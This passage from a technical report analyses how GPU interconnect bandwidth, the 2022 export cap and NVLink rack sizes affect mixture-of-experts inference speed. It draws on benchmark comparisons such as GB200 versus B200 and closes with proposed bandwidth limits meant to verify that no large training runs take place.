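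Still, the 2022 rule applied per chip, and Chinese buyers would have wanted a rack of 72 capped GPUs, because the GPUs would exchange data at 200 GB/s, four times the speed of a 400 Gb/s NIC. Huawei has built something similar with its own chips. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that links 384 of them, although Blablová and Rahman put the speed of its links at less than half that of NVLink. The system places one of DeepSeek-R1's experts on each of 320 chip dies. By Huawei's own count, it generates more tokens per unit of computing power than DeepSeek reported for its H800s.

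### Generating text

Inference means running a finished model. The model first reads the whole prompt, then writes its answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on the one before it, so every exchange between GPUs adds to the user's wait. A GPU can stay busy in the meantime by working on other users' tokens, but that doesn't make any single answer arrive sooner.

Inference speed also affects training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a program or another model scores them, and training then favours the better ones, so slow links can hold up both the writing and the training. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a report on one of Nvidia's own models, describes a scheduler on GB200 racks that could split a group of experts across two racks, which sent the group's traffic over InfiniBand. It reports that keeping every group inside one rack raised the throughput of the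 whole reinforcement-learning process by 20%.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how fast DeepSeek-V3 could write at best. They assume that each GPU holds one expert and handles about 32 tokens at a time. Each token's vector has about 7,000 numbers and goes to nine experts, the eight that the router picks and the shared one. The dispatch uses one byte per number and the combine uses two:

(1 + 2) × 32 × 9 × 7,000 ≈ 6 MB per GPU and layer

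A 400 Gb/s NIC carries that in 121 microseconds. If the GPU alternates between two batches, computing one while it transfers the other, and both jobs take equally long, a token spends 242 microseconds in each layer. Over 61 layers that is 14.76 milliseconds per token, or 67 tokens a second.

With the 900 GB/s links of a 72-GPU rack, each layer's transfers take 6.7 microseconds instead of 121. The limit becomes 0.82 milliseconds per token, or about 1,200 tokens a second, which is 18 times higher because the links are 18 times as fast. Both limits are theoretical, and Zhao and colleagues note that nobody has tested the higher one.

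The rack figure is especially optimistic. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 routed experts per layer, so each of 64 GPUs would hold four. Even with 8-bit numbers, reading four experts from memory takes about 22 microseconds at a Blackwell GPU's 8,000 GB/s. That is more than three times as long as the transfers take, so memory would limit the speed well before it reached 1,200 tokens a second.

An H100 cluster would also be limited to 67 tokens a second, so the export cap did not cause this limit. With one expert per GPU, the experts occupy 32 servers of eight GPUs each, and about 97% of the experts are in a different server from any given token. Nearly all the traffic therefore goes through the NICs, which run at the same speed in H100 servers.

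The cap would matter if the GPUs were in a rack. At 200 GB/s, each layer's transfers would take 30 microseconds, so each token would take at least 3.7 milliseconds, which limits speed to about 270 tokens a second. That is four times as fast as InfiniBand, but on DeepSeek's assumptions the uncapped rack would be 4.5 times as fast as the capped one. If reading the experts from memory takes 22 microseconds, the uncapped rack would be only about 1.4 times as fast.

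Measurements confirm that large linked groups help with inference, but only at some answer speeds. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* reports May 2026 tests comparing a GB200 rack with eight-GPU B200 servers on a model with the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3. The chips are from the same generation, and Nvidia's engineers supplied the settings for both systems. The table shows how many tokens each GPU handled per second, prompts and answers combined, at different answer speeds per user.

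| Tokens per second for each user | GB200 rack, per GPU | B200 servers, per GPU | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14,125 | 12,292 | 1.15 |
| 75 | 9,379 | 6,968 | 1.35 |
| 100 | 6,781 | 3,047 | 2.23 |
| 125 | 4,130 | 941 | 4.39 |
| 175 | 826 | 429 | 1.93 |
| 250 | 186 | 193 | 0.97 |

At low speeds, each GPU serves many users at once and spends most of its time on arithmetic, so the links matter little. At the highest speeds, both systems work best with groups of eight, and the rack loses its advantage. In between, the rack can spread the experts over as many as 32 GPUs without leaving NVLink. The peak of 4.39, at 125 tokens a second, is less certain than the other values because it is interpolated between the listed rack measurements at 91 and 164.

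*One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* (2026) found the same pattern in a single layer. With 128 tokens on each GPU, spreading the experts over 64 GPUs instead of eight cut the layer's time from 182 to 103 microseconds. There was no comparable gain with one token per GPU, because each GPU then uses only a few experts whatever the size of the group. Very large batches also showed no comparable gain, because arithmetic takes up most of the time and a larger group does not reduce the arithmetic per GPU.

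Another SemiAnalysis test, *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on Kimi K2.5*, is weaker evidence for large groups than it appears. It reports a peak of 12,587 tokens per second per GPU on a rack and 4,021 on a B200 server, a ratio of 3.1. But the rack reached its peak with the experts on only eight GPUs, a group that would also fit inside a B200 server, so much of the difference must come from the settings.

All of these comparisons are between NVLink and the network. The speed of NVLink inside an eight-GPU server matters most when the developer uses tensor parallelism. GPUs must read the model's weights from memory to generate each token, and tensor parallelism lets them read their shares at the same time. In a simplified example from Patel and Nishball that leaves out communication between GPUs, a model with about 1.8 trillion parameters on 16 GPUs generates 4.4 tokens a second for each user if a pipeline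 splits the layers among the GPUs, and 69.9 if all 16 GPUs work on every layer.

When communication time matters, splitting a layer across servers lowers throughput substantially. Patel and Nishball simulated a GPT-4-sized model on H200s, which have the same NVLink as the H100. Throughput per GPU fell by about 23% as soon as more than eight GPUs shared a layer, because the all-reduces had to cross the slower network between servers. H800 and H100 servers would both face that drop.

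Within one server, the H800 is at a greater disadvantage when reading a prompt than in training. Reading a prompt takes only a forward pass, which has a third of a training step's arithmetic but half of its all-reduces. In the worked example of a GPT-3-sized layer split across eight GPUs, the H800 therefore takes roughly 25% longer than the H100, compared with 18% in training. There is also no backward pass during which the transfers could run without adding as much time.

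Slower links affect answer generation less. If eight GPUs serve 32 users with a 175-billion-parameter model stored in 8-bit numbers, reading the weights takes each GPU about 6.5 milliseconds per token. The all-reduces add 0.6 milliseconds on an H100 and 1.3 on an H800, so the H800 is about 10% slower. With fewer users, the transfers shrink and the difference nearly disappears.

### Limits meant to stop training

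Researchers who want a bandwidth limit that prevents large training runs propose something very different from the 2022 cap. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) studies such limits, which are meant to let a company or country show others that it is running AI models without training large new ones. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that works on AI risk, supervised the study.

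Their limit applies to the links between servers, not to NVLink. They propose a threshold of 1 to 10 megabits per second, and they found that a hard limit of 1 MB/s kept their test training runs from finishing in a reasonable time. The eight NICs of an H800 server together carry 400 GB/s each way, 400,000 times that limit. The 2022 rule, by comparison, cut the H100's NVLink bandwidth by a factor of 2.25. At 1 MB/s, the 50 MB of activations that one GPT-3 pipeline stage passes to the next for each sequence would take 50 seconds to arrive, instead of a millisecond.
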